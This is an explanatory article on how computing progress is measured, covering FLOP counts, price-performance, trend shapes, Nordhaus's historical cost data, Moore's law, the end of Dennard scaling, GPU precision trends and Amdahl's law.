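# Measures of computing progress and the trends they show

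## Computing speed, doubling times and trend shapes

Computing progress is improvement in how much calculation machines can do, how quickly they do it and what it costs. It has continued for more than a century, through mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. People usually describe it as exponential, most famously in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That description fits some measures of progress much better than others. As machines get faster, a given calculation takes less time, more calculation fits into a day, and more programs run fast enough to be useful. These three improvements follow different curves, so extrapolating one can give a misleading forecast of another.

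### Operations, speed and price

An operation is one elementary step of arithmetic or logic, such as adding or comparing two numbers. Most scientific and AI work uses floating-point numbers, which a computer stores as a whole number of fixed length and an exponent, similar to scientific notation such as 6.02 × 10^23. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is an operation on such numbers. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, defines it as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers.

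FLOP counts are not always comparable. Chips process short numbers (16 bits, say) faster than long ones (64 bits), so a count of operations means little without the length of the numbers. Many chips can also multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in a single step, which some people count as one operation and others as two. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of essays on AI hardware, warns about both problems. A factor of two hardly affects a trend that spans decades, but it makes a big difference when choosing between two chips from the same year.

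Raw speed is the number of operations a machine performs per second, while the total number of operations in a computation is a quantity, like a distance. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total, however long the training lasted. Supercomputer rankings use speed instead. In November 2026, TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly list of the world's most powerful supercomputers, ranked the Chinese machine LineShine first at 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, 10^25 operations would take about 53 days, while a machine a thousand times slower would take 144 years.

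The abbreviations add to the confusion between quantity and rate, since "FLOPs" often means a number of operations and "FLOPS" operations per second. Writing FLOP for the quantity and FLOP/s for the rate is safer. The petaflop/s-day, a common unit, has a rate in its name but measures a quantity, just as a kilowatt-hour measures energy. It equals 10^15 operations per second for 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

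The speed on a data sheet is usually a theoretical peak, which machines rarely reach because memory and wiring rarely deliver data as fast as the processors can use it. LineShine's measured speed is 80% of its peak. El Capitan, the American machine it displaced in June, has a higher peak (2.82 exaflop/s against 2.74) but is slower in the test because it reaches only 64% of that peak, according to TOP500's June table.

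Price-performance is the number of operations per second, or the total number of operations, that a dollar buys. For AI chips it has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the chips that buyers purchased in each quarter and divided it by what they paid, adjusted for inflation. It weighted each operation by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The result rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025.

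Growth between those two points was uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With only twelve quarters of data, Epoch AI estimates that the underlying rate is between 36% and 66% a year.

Raw speed and price-performance can also grow at very different rates. Nvidia's GB300 chip has about 200 times the performance of Nvidia's 2016 P100 but costs about 5.5 times as much, so performance per dollar has grown only about 37-fold.

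### The shapes of trends

A chart of any of these measures has time on the horizontal axis and the measure, y, on the vertical axis. Equal distances represent equal amounts on an ordinary vertical axis (10, 20, 30) but equal factors on a logarithmic one (10, 100, 1,000), so the same data can look quite different on the two.

| Trend | Formula | Ordinary axis | Logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
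| Linear | y = a + bt | Straight line | Climbs ever more slowly |
| Exponential | y = y₀ × 2^(t/T) | Curves upward | Straight line |
| Double exponential | log y = a + e^(b + ct) | Curves upward very sharply | Curves upward |
| Hyperbolic | y = C / (t* − t) | Becomes vertical at date t* | Becomes vertical at date t* |
| S-curve (logistic) | y = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))) | An S shape | Straight at first, then bends flat |

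A **linear** trend adds the same amount, b, every year. Epoch AI's index of AI model capabilities has followed one since September 2024, gaining 14 points a year.

An **exponential** trend multiplies by the same factor every year. Its formula is y = y₀ × 2^(t/T), where y₀ is the value in year 0, t is the number of years since then and T is the doubling time. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log y₀ + (log 2 / T) × t. This is the equation of a straight line, which is why people who study technology so often use logarithmic charts. An exponential trend can be slow, like the growth of a savings account at 1% interest, although in everyday speech "exponential" tends to mean "fast". Exponential decline also gives a straight line on a logarithmic axis, sloping downwards. On an ordinary axis it drops steeply and then flattens out just above zero.

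In a **superexponential** trend the percentage growth rate itself rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. One example is the double exponential, which stays finite at every date. Another is the **hyperbolic** trend, which grows without limit as it approaches a finite date, t*. If t* is 40 years away, the quantity doubles after 20 years, again after another 10, again after another 5, and so on, with infinitely many doublings before the 40 years are up.

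Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues found a formula that covers several of these shapes at once. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, used

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where α and β set the starting level and the pace, and λ (lambda) sets the shape. With λ at 1 the formula gives a straight line. As λ approaches 0 it turns into an exponential, and at −1 it is the simple hyperbola from the table. Any negative λ, with β positive, makes y infinite in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β. When they fitted the formula to six long historical series on storage, communication and calculation, λ came out below zero every time.

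That is decent evidence against a plain exponential, but not much evidence for a hyperbola. No physical machine can be infinitely fast, so a hyperbolic trend has to break down before the date when it would reach infinite speed. Two other shapes, the double exponential and a pair of exponentials joined at a break, fitted the same data about as well. All three curves lie close together over the years with records and diverge widely after that.

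The early part of an **S-curve** looks much like an exponential. The logistic version has a ceiling, K, and reaches half of it at the midpoint date, m. Its percentage growth rate is k × (1 − y/K), where y is the current level, so it still grows at 99% of its initial rate when y is 1% of the ceiling, and at 90% when y is 10% of the ceiling. The early years alone therefore give little sign of where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

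### Doubling times and orders of magnitude

There are several ways to state the speed of an exponential trend. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ g

doubling time in years = 0.301 / (orders of magnitude per year)

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, often shortened to OOM, and 0.301 is the logarithm of 2 in base ten. Epoch AI publishes its growth rates in all three forms:

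| Quantity | Factor per year | Doubling time | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used to train frontier language models (since 2020) | 5 | 5.2 months | 0.7 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | 0.40 |
| AI chip performance per dollar (since 2023) | 1.49 | 1.7 years | 0.17 |

Doubling times are the most familiar of the three and the easiest to picture, but they are awkward to calculate with because they do not add. According to Epoch AI, spending on training runs grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the performance that a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.49. Operations per training run should therefore grow by 0.54 + 0.17 = 0.71 orders of magnitude a year. This is close to the 0.7 in the table, though partly by luck, because the figures cover different periods. With doubling times in months, the same calculation is 1 / (1/6.6 + 1/20.9), or about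 5 months, which is hard to work out mentally.

Orders of magnitude also make it easy to work out when a trend will reach a threshold. Going from 10^25 to 10^28 operations is an increase of three orders of magnitude, which takes a little over four years at 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. But fractions of an order of magnitude mean little to most readers, few of whom would recognize "0.1 OOMs" as a 26% increase.

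Growth of 200% means a quantity has tripled, but many people read it as a doubling.

### What makes a good measure of performance

All of these conversions assume that the number on the vertical axis is meaningful. Acuaviva, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Quantum Computers*, list the properties of an ideal performance measure, drawn from the older literature on ordinary computers. It should be practical to obtain and repeatable, meaning that it gives the same value each time someone runs the same test. It should be reliable, meaning that a better machine always gets a better score, and consistent, meaning that its units and definition are the same for every machine. It should also be linear, so that twice the score means twice the performance.

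Repeatability is the easier half of the problem. Ross Cunniff, who chairs a graphics subcommittee at the benchmarking body SPEC, says in GfxSpeak's *Lies, damned lies, and benchmarks* that, as a rule of thumb, up to 5% variation between runs is acceptable. That is very little noise for long-term trends, because at 49% growth a year, 5% is about six weeks of progress.

Linearity is harder to achieve, and familiar measures lack it. Clock rate, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, is easy to measure and highly repeatable. But it leaves out how much work the processor does in each cycle, so a chip with twice the clock rate may be less than twice as fast, or even slower. Acuaviva and colleagues also judge FLOP/s to be unreliable, nonlinear and inconsistent, partly because manufacturers have used different rules for what counts as an operation. More fundamentally, a count of operations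 includes everything the machine did, useful or not, whereas the time it took to finish a program reflects what it accomplished.

The measured speed of current supercomputers can depend heavily on the choice of test. The main TOP500 ranking uses the HPL test, in which machines solve a very large set of linear equations with high-precision numbers. A companion test, HPCG, comes closer to the data-heavy patterns of real scientific programs, and HPL-MxP lets machines do part of the work with lower-precision numbers. In TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine beats El Capitan by about 22% on HPL and 26% on HPCG, but El Capitan is more than twice as fast on HPL-MxP, at 16.7 exaflop/s against 7.92. LineShine's speed on HPCG is 0.022 exaflop/s, one hundredth of its HPL speed.

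A measure can be useful without being linear. Acuaviva and colleagues give the example of the Richter scale for earthquakes, where one extra point means ten times the ground motion. Taking logarithms is a monotone transformation, which means it keeps all values in the same order. If one machine scores 100 and another 1,000, their logarithms are 2 and 3, so the second machine still ranks higher.

Replacing speeds with their logarithms keeps the machines in the same order but changes the shape of the trend. Speeds of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 in successive decades grow exponentially, while their logarithms, 0, 1, 2 and 3, rise in a straight line. Whether progress is exponential or linear therefore depends on whether users get equal value from equal increases in speed or from equal multiples of it, and data on the machines alone cannot establish which is true.

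### A machine that doubles in speed every two years

A simple example makes it possible to follow one trend through several measures. A machine performs 10^9 operations per second in year 0, and its successors double in speed every two years:

speed in year t = 10^9 × 2^(t/2) operations per second

This is growth of about 41%, or 0.15 orders of magnitude, a year. The machine performs 32 billion operations per second in year 10, about a trillion in year 20 and about 10^15 in year 40. For simplicity, the example assumes that every model costs the same, runs at full speed on every program and performs the same kind of operation. Real machines meet none of these assumptions, but under them raw speed and price-performance rise at the same rate, and any difference between the curves comes from the measure, not the hardware.

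There are three natural questions to ask about this machine.

- **How long does this calculation take?** The answer is the fixed-calculation time, and it shrinks towards zero.
- **How much can be done in a day?** The answer is the fixed-time workload. Counted in operations, it grows exponentially, at the same rate as the speed.
- **How many useful programs are now practical?** The answer, the practical-program count, depends on how many operations each useful program needs. It may climb in a straight line, follow an S-curve or rise in jumps.

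Designers of benchmarks have long fixed either the work or the time. The classic Whetstone and Dhrystone tests time a fixed set of work. SLALOM, which calculates how light spreads through a scene, fixes the time and scores the accuracy of the answer. Neither approach counts how many different programs have become worth running, although that is why many buyers want a faster machine.

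## The historical record of speed and cost

The speed of computing machines has never doubled on a fixed schedule. Calculating hardware barely improved in the decades before the Second World War. It has improved enormously since, but the pace has varied more than threefold from one decade to the next.

### One scale for clerks and computers

The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, rated 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006, on a single scale of computer power. One unit is the power of a person calculating by hand who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds.

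No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus linked several together. He scored devices up to about 1944 by how fast they could add, since most could do little else. For computers from then until about 1975, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation that combines memory, calculation time, input-output time and word length (the number of bits in a standard number). For later machines he used benchmarks, most recently the SPEC suite, which times programs for tasks such as file compression, chess and computational chemistry.

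A chain like this can drift, because small errors at each link build up. As a check, Nordhaus timed a 1.7-gigahertz Dell PC on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications, then put the times into a formula from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

computer power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

The numerator is roughly the information, in bits, that one operation handles. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. A clerk with a one-digit memory (3.3 bits) who works on five-digit numbers (16.6 bits) scores 16.0 / 16.1, or almost exactly 1. The Dell scores 4.7 × 10^11, compared with 4.1 × 10^11 on the chained scale. These two figures are very close given that the scale spans eleven orders of magnitude, but the check covers only addition and multiplication.

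The early data are much weaker. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered the speed and price figures reasonably reliable for only 12, and estimates for the same machine differ by as much as a factor of three.

Between 1850 and 2006, speed rose about 2 trillion-fold. The inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation fell by a factor of 7 trillion, and its cost in hours of labor by a factor of 73 trillion. Cost includes running the machine and the capital tied up in it, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year. On average, the cost halved about every 3.6 years, but only the decade from 1975 to 1985 came close to that pace:

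| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of a calculation | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% (indistinguishable from zero) | More than a century |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 14 months |

Nordhaus published these as logarithmic rates, which look larger. The 52% for 1985–1995, for example, appears as 74.3%, because e^(−0.743) is 0.48.

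Before World War II, the best machines were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a person with a pencil. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan at adding 50 numbers, averaging 75 seconds to the operator's 120. The trend broke around 1944, although the data are not precise enough to rule out the years just before or after.

The 1945 break is very secure, but the exact rates for later decades are less certain. An earlier draft, Nordhaus's *The Progress of Computing* (2001), used 107 devices and placed the slowest postwar decade in the 1960s rather than 1975–1985. Nordhaus could not explain either slowdown. The estimated rate also depends on the benchmark. Two PC benchmarks run on the same 30 machines from 1998 and 1999 showed performance per dollar improving by 27% and 46% a year.

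Speed and cost also sometimes improved at different rates. The median device of the 1980s was only twice as fast as that of the 1970s, but its calculations cost about one-twelfth as much. It also had half the memory, which suggests that small, cheap personal computers had entered the sample.

### What people mean by Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted five data points on the number of components per chip, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) traces the idea's later history. Moore's claim was about the chips with the lowest manufacturing cost per component. Their component count had doubled every year, and he expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years and switched from these chips to the most complex ones.

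The popular figure of 18 months came from one of Moore's colleagues at Intel, who combined Moore's two-year rule with rising clock speeds. By the 1990s, people were also using "Moore's law" for the power of processors and whole computers, and for the price of computing. More transistors don't guarantee improvement in any of these, because they make a program faster only if designers find a use for them, and make computing cheaper only if manufacturers cut prices.

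Over the long run, the number of transistors per chip has doubled about every two years. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip in 1971 and 42 million for Intel's Pentium 4 in 2000, a doubling every 2.05 years. If the number had doubled every 18 months, the Pentium 4 would have had about 1.5 billion transistors, roughly 35 times the actual number. For transistor density, Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future* finds a doubling time of 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002.

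Growth between those endpoints was uneven. Tuomi fitted separate trends to Intel's processors and found that transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 arrived in the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Counts then jumped as Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. One Celeron went from 7.5 million transistors to 19 million within a few months in 1998, almost entirely because of added on-chip memory. Memory packs transistors more densely than logic does, so part of the later growth reflects a change in what the chip contained.

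Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in growth. Over 40 years, a measure that doubles every year grows eight orders of magnitude more than one that doubles every three years.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were also faster, at no cost in heat. Robert Dennard's team at IBM had described the underlying rule in 1974. The power that one patch of a chip consumes is roughly

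power = N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of transistors in the patch, C is the capacitance of each one (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. Suppose engineers shrink every length to 0.7 of its old value. Twice as many transistors now fit in the patch. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of what they were, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. The new power is 2 × 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about 1 times the old, so the patch does nearly three times as much switching with the same heat.

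Clock speeds rose from about 5 megahertz in the 1981 IBM PC to 2 gigahertz in 2000, doubling every 2.2 years. At that pace a processor in 2026 would run at about 7,000 gigahertz, but real ones run at a few gigahertz. Smaller transistors could run faster without producing more heat per unit of chip area only while voltages fell, and voltages stopped falling because very small transistors leak current even when they are off. At a constant voltage, a shrink that fits twice as many transistors into the same area doubles the heat if clock speed rises by 40%, because each transistor uses 0.7 times as much energy per switch but switches 1.4 times as often (2 × 0.7 × 1.4 ≈ 2). Even if the clock speed stays the same, heat rises by 40%.

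Chipmakers used their extra transistors to add cores, which are complete processors that share a chip. Two cores can finish two separate jobs in the time one core takes to finish one, but they help much less with a single job whose steps must happen in order.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found this difference in SPEC test results, mostly from servers. SPEC publishes a "speed" score, based on the time to finish one task, and a "rate" score, based on how many tasks a machine completes in a given time. Improvement in the speed scores slowed after about 2005, while the rate scores kept improving at their earlier pace until about 2015.

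Coyle and Hampton also matched the scores to processor prices and added data on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. They published their results as base-ten logarithms, which convert to these yearly falls in cost:

| Measure | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors, one task (whole numbers) | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| Ordinary processors, one task (floating-point) | 30% | 17% | 15% rise |
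| Ordinary processors, many tasks (whole numbers) | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| Ordinary processors, many tasks (floating-point) | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| GPUs (32-bit floating-point) | No data | 28% | 17% |

The GPU series begins in 2006, and the 5% in the top row is too small to distinguish from zero. Coyle and Hampton think demand from AI and other heavy computing may have helped push up the price of good floating-point performance, and pandemic shortages may have added to it. Their summary dates the slowdown in the fall of costs to the mid-2010s, but their figures show that the yearly fall for ordinary processors had already roughly halved after 2005. GPUs slowed as well, though they started from a faster rate of decline and kept more of it.

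Price-performance kept improving after clock speeds stopped rising, but no longer at a steady rate. How much the improvement slowed for a buyer depends on whether their work can be split into parallel pieces.

### Memory and storage

Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) collected several more trends that had departed from exponential growth. The essay responded to popular books that described almost all of information technology as growing exponentially.

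Progress in DRAM, the main working memory of a computer, has slowed. For about 20 years manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of a DRAM chip every three years, or doubled it every 18 months. From 1998 capacity doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Growth in capacity per dollar slowed too. The cost of SRAM, a faster kind of memory located close to the processor, fell sharply in the 1980s and has fallen more slowly since.

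The trend in hard drive prices changed for a different reason. Cost per gigabyte fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand in October 2011 destroyed several drive factories. Prices rose and then stayed comparatively flat, at least into 2014. Storage firms that had planned on the old trend struggled to offer prices as low as they had expected.

Muehlhauser and Rieber judged that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially. Coyle and Hampton's later evidence is better for the years after 2005, because it uses timed programs and a formal test for changes in slope. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a ten-year slowdown is hard to see on a logarithmic chart that spans a century.

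### Testing the exponential

The same difficulty affects any attempt to find the shape of the long-run trend. Nagy and colleagues tested six series, which cover storage density, bandwidth, calculation speed and the cost of each. Five of the six reach back to the nineteenth century. The team kept only record-breaking machines, so missing data on mediocre ones could not distort the trend.

An ordinary straight-line fit to logarithms assumes that each observation's deviation from the line is independent of the others. Technology data violate this assumption because machines from neighboring years tend to lie on the same side of the trend. Nagy and colleagues allowed nearby errors to be correlated, with the correlation fading over time, and still found the shape parameter λ significantly below zero in every series, which rules out a plain exponential.

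Under their formula, the doubling time changes by 0.693 × λ years per year, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If λ were −0.05, for instance, doubling times would shrink by about four months every decade. When λ is negative, the doubling time falls linearly and reaches zero on the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite. The standard errors on the estimated dates were too large for the estimates to mean much.

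To compare shapes, the team used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters:

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. Two exponentials joined at a break scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, despite having one more parameter. The hyperbola scored better than the double exponential in four. Most of these gaps were small, so the scores do not establish which curve is best. Two joined exponentials also did better than a single exponential in every series under a separate likelihood-ratio test.

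The case against a smooth hyperbola is stronger than these scores suggest. A hyperbola requires halving times to shrink continuously, but Nordhaus's went from 18 months to 39, then to 11, then to 14. Nagy and colleagues also took their data from a compilation published in 2006, so the series end about when single-task speed began to slow. They reject a constant growth rate for the past century and a half, but their test provides almost no evidence about the period after the series end.

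### Overlapping S-curves

One explanation for long exponential growth is that industries move from one technology to the next. Each technology's progress follows an S-curve, which flattens as it nears limits such as heat. Before that happens, manufacturers switch to a successor with higher limits. Computing moved this way from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. When clock speeds stalled, manufacturers made a similar switch to multicore chips.

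The arithmetic is simple. If a new technology arrives every D years with a ceiling r times as high as the last, the chain as a whole grows by a factor of r every D years. Its doubling time is

D × log 2 / log r

A ceiling that rises a thousandfold every 20 years doubles every two years. Growth speeds up and slows down within each technology, but over a century the curve looks fairly straight.

A jump also depends on the rest of the computer and on the market. A faster chip is no use in a computer whose memory or cooling cannot keep up. The number of buyers tends to follow its own S-curve, as existing users introduce others until the market fills. Each generation of chip factories is more expensive than the last, so manufacturers need a growing market to pay for the next one.

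A succession of technologies, each following an S-curve, explains the persistence of growth better than Moore's law does, because growth began before the integrated circuit existed. But the S-curves produce steady exponential growth only if the time between technologies and the ratio between successive ceilings stay roughly constant, which the curves themselves don't guarantee. If the next technology is ten years late, growth flattens until it arrives.

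### Tuomi against Kurzweil

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil drew the best-known chart of such a chain. It plots how many calculations per second $1,000 has bought since 1900, across five technologies. The number rises by about 14 orders of magnitude in a century, which implies an average doubling time of 2.2 years. Kurzweil has argued that the growth rate is itself rising exponentially, and has used the trend to forecast when specific advances in AI will happen.

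The early part of Kurzweil's chart is the least reliable. Muehlhauser and Rieber could not find the sources for a version that runs to 2010, or establish whether Kurzweil had adjusted it for inflation. In the 2001 draft, Nordhaus used tables by Moravec and Kurzweil but found no explanation of the figures for devices before 1945, and asked the compilers without getting a useful answer. Nordhaus then traced at least partial performance data for 10 of the 18 earliest devices. In Nordhaus's 2007 series, which has more and better data, the cost of calculation hardly falls before 1945, so the steady rise that Kurzweil's chart shows from 1900 is doubtful.

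Tuomi argued more broadly that Moore's law had never been valid in any of its common forms. Tuomi's evidence on prices came mostly from economists' quality-adjusted estimates for desktop computers. By one set of estimates, prices fell by 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. By another method, they fell by only 17% a year from 1995 to 2000. Tuomi concluded that prices had not followed an exponential trend and that economists did not know how to measure them.

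Tuomi's case against an 18-month halving time is weaker than the case against a constant rate. Tuomi converts the first three figures into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months, but ordinary compounding gives 42, 20 and 16 months. On those numbers, prices in the late 1990s fell slightly faster than the popular version of the law requires.

Kurzweil replied that two familiar computers could not have existed if Tuomi were right. The first, at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and executed a quarter of a million instructions per second. The second, a recent $2,000 computer, executed a billion per second. If the first cost $3 million, price-performance had improved about six-million-fold in roughly 36 years, doubling every 19 months.

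That comparison is good evidence of rapid progress, which Tuomi had not denied, but it doesn't show that the rate was constant, because an exponential curve can pass through any two rising points. Muehlhauser and Rieber concluded that Tuomi used "exponential" to mean growth by a fixed percentage each year, while Kurzweil meant something much looser.

Another difference is that Tuomi's figures cover whole computers, including the disk, case and software, while Kurzweil's cover only calculation. Nordhaus gives the example of an $809 Dell from late 2005 that contained a $218 processor. Between 1969 and 2004, the official US price index for computers and related equipment fell by about 17% a year after inflation. The cost of computing power in Nordhaus's series fell by about 40% a year over nearly the same period. The 40% figure is the relevant one for forecasting how much calculation people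 can afford, provided they don't also have to buy other equipment, such as a screen.

### AI chips and shorter numbers

GPUs have become the main hardware for AI, and the best long record of them covers Nvidia's datacenter chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found very different doubling times for different parts of the same chips:

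| Measure | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|
| 16-bit floating-point speed | 1.43 |
| 32-bit floating-point speed | 1.67 |
| 64-bit floating-point speed | 2.05 to 3.79 |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 |
| Release price | 5.03 |
| Power consumption | 15 |

Unlike the processors of the Dennard era, these chips have become faster partly by using more power, and their prices have risen. Subtracting the growth in price from the growth in 16-bit speed gives a doubling time of about two years for speed per dollar: 1 / (1/1.43 − 1/5.03) = 2.0. This agrees with an estimate by Hobbhahn and colleagues, cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), that the price-performance of GPUs for machine learning doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's figure of 49% a year since 2023, a doubling time of 1.7 years, is a little faster. For 64-bit arithmetic,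 the same subtraction gives a doubling time of about three and a half years at best.

The gap between 16-bit and 64-bit speed comes from deliberate design choices. Many scientific simulations need 64-bit precision, but neural networks can work with much less, and circuits for numbers with fewer bits are smaller and faster. Nvidia built 16-bit arithmetic into its GPUs in 2016. A year later it added Tensor Cores, specialized units for multiplying grids of numbers. Each of the first Tensor Cores could multiply two 4 × 4 grids and add a third in one clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. By 2024 Nvidia's chips could also work directly on 4-bit numbers.

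An operation on 4-bit numbers counts as one FLOP, just like an operation on 64-bit numbers. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, while a 16-bit number has 65,536 possible bit patterns. Anyone who plots the highest advertised speed of each generation is therefore counting smaller and smaller units of work.

Del Sozzo and colleagues make this criticism of "Huang's law", a claim about GPU performance named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The law combines 16-bit results for older chips with results down to 4 bits for newer ones, and they calculate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. In the version that Coyle and Hampton plot, performance doubles every 1.08 years. The switch to shorter numbers could produce such a figure. At 1.43 years per doubling, 16-bit speed doubles seven times in a decade. If each halving of number length also doubles speed, going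 from 16 bits to 4 adds two doublings. That makes nine doublings in ten years, or one every 1.1 years.

The extra growth from shortening numbers has a hard limit, because chip designers can halve a 4-bit number only twice more before they reach a single bit. Only programs that work with short numbers benefit from this growth, so a plain FLOP count overstates progress much more for a weather forecaster than for an AI company. Epoch AI's bit-weighted measure avoids this problem by giving less weight to operations on shorter numbers.

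Even at a fixed precision, the measured growth rate depends on what analysts count. Del Sozzo and colleagues count Tensor Cores toward a chip's 16-bit speed and find that it grows by about 62% a year. Some earlier studies tracked Tensor Cores separately and found rates 26 to 37 percentage points lower. Including them makes sense for AI, which consists largely of the matrix multiplications that Tensor Cores perform, but programs that cannot use them gain much less.

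Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data move between memory and the processor, has grown more slowly than every other performance measure except memory size and some chips' 64-bit speed. At these rates, 16-bit speed grows about 128-fold in ten years and bandwidth about eightfold. A program that spends nearly all its time waiting for data would therefore run only about eight times as fast on a chip ten years newer.

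## Time to finish a fixed calculation

The most direct way to compare two computers is to time the same program on both. In the Spanish textbook *Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos*, Molero, Juiz and Rodeño (2004) define a computer's performance as the inverse of this time. A machine that takes five minutes therefore has four times the performance of one that takes 20, a speedup of four. Molero and colleagues warn that a different program could give a different ratio.

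For one unchanging program, the running time depends on two numbers:

T = W / S

Here W is the work in operations, S is the machine's speed in operations per second, and T is the time in seconds. If W stays fixed while S grows exponentially, T shrinks exponentially. Take the example machine from earlier, which starts at 10^9 operations per second and doubles in speed every two years, and give it a calculation of 10^15 operations:

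T = 10^15 / (10^9 × 2^(t/2)) = 10^6 × 2^(−t/2) seconds

| Year | Operations per second | Running time | Time saved by the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^9 | 11.6 days | 5.8 days |
| 10 | 3.2 × 10^10 | 8.7 hours | 4.3 hours |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^12 | 16 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10^13 | 31 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 40 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 1 second | Half a second |

Each doubling of speed halves the running time. Running time therefore falls by the same percentage every year, but the amount saved shrinks from days to a fraction of a second. The total saving can never exceed the original 11.6 days, and half of that comes in the first two years. On a linear axis, progress seems to stop after about a decade, even though the machines are still improving at the same rate.

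The percentages can also mislead. In this example, speed rises by 41% a year while running time falls by 29%, but both figures describe the same trend, because 1/1.41 is 0.71.

Since log T = log W − log S, the running time T of a calculation with a fixed number of operations W falls as steeply on a logarithmic axis as the speed S rises. A larger calculation has a higher line with the same slope. A calculation with a thousand times as many operations reaches any given running time about 20 years later.

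### When running time falls in a straight line

Suppose instead that a calculation takes ten hours today and that each year's new machine takes one hour less. This sounds like modest, steady progress. But the running time is now 10 − t hours, so the speed is

S = W / (10 − t)

This is the hyperbola from the earlier table of trends, and it reaches infinity in year 10. The machine is twice as fast as the original in year 5, five times as fast in year 8 and ten times as fast in year 9. It is a hundred times as fast about five weeks before the end of year 10, when the calculation takes six minutes. Engineers have to make the machine 11% faster to save the first hour, but they have to double its speed to go from two hours to one. The straight-line decline has to end before the calculation time reaches zero, because no speed is high enough to eliminate the last hour entirely.

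If speed instead rises by the same amount each year, so that the machine is two, three, four and five times as fast as the original in successive years, the ten-hour calculation takes 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2 hours. The time falls quickly at first, then more and more slowly, and never reaches zero.

Speed is inversely proportional to the time a fixed calculation takes, so an exponential trend in one is also exponential in the other. This isn't true of linear trends, so anyone who extends a straight line through a few falling running times is forecasting hyperbolic growth in speed, perhaps without realizing it.

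### Amdahl's law

Dividing W by S assumes that the whole program benefits from the extra speed. That is often false when the speed comes from adding processors, because some steps need the result of the step before.

Suppose a program takes time T₁ on one processor and spends a share s of that time on such steps. If k processors divide the rest equally, the running time becomes

T = s × T₁ + (1 − s) × T₁ / k

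and the speedup is

T₁ / T = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

As k grows, the second term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, so the speedup approaches 1/s but never exceeds it. If s is 5%, the limit is a twentyfold speedup. For example, a run that takes 20 hours on one processor has one hour of work that processors cannot share and 19 hours that they can. With 19 processors it takes two hours, and with 190 it takes 1.1 hours, but no number of processors can bring it below one hour.

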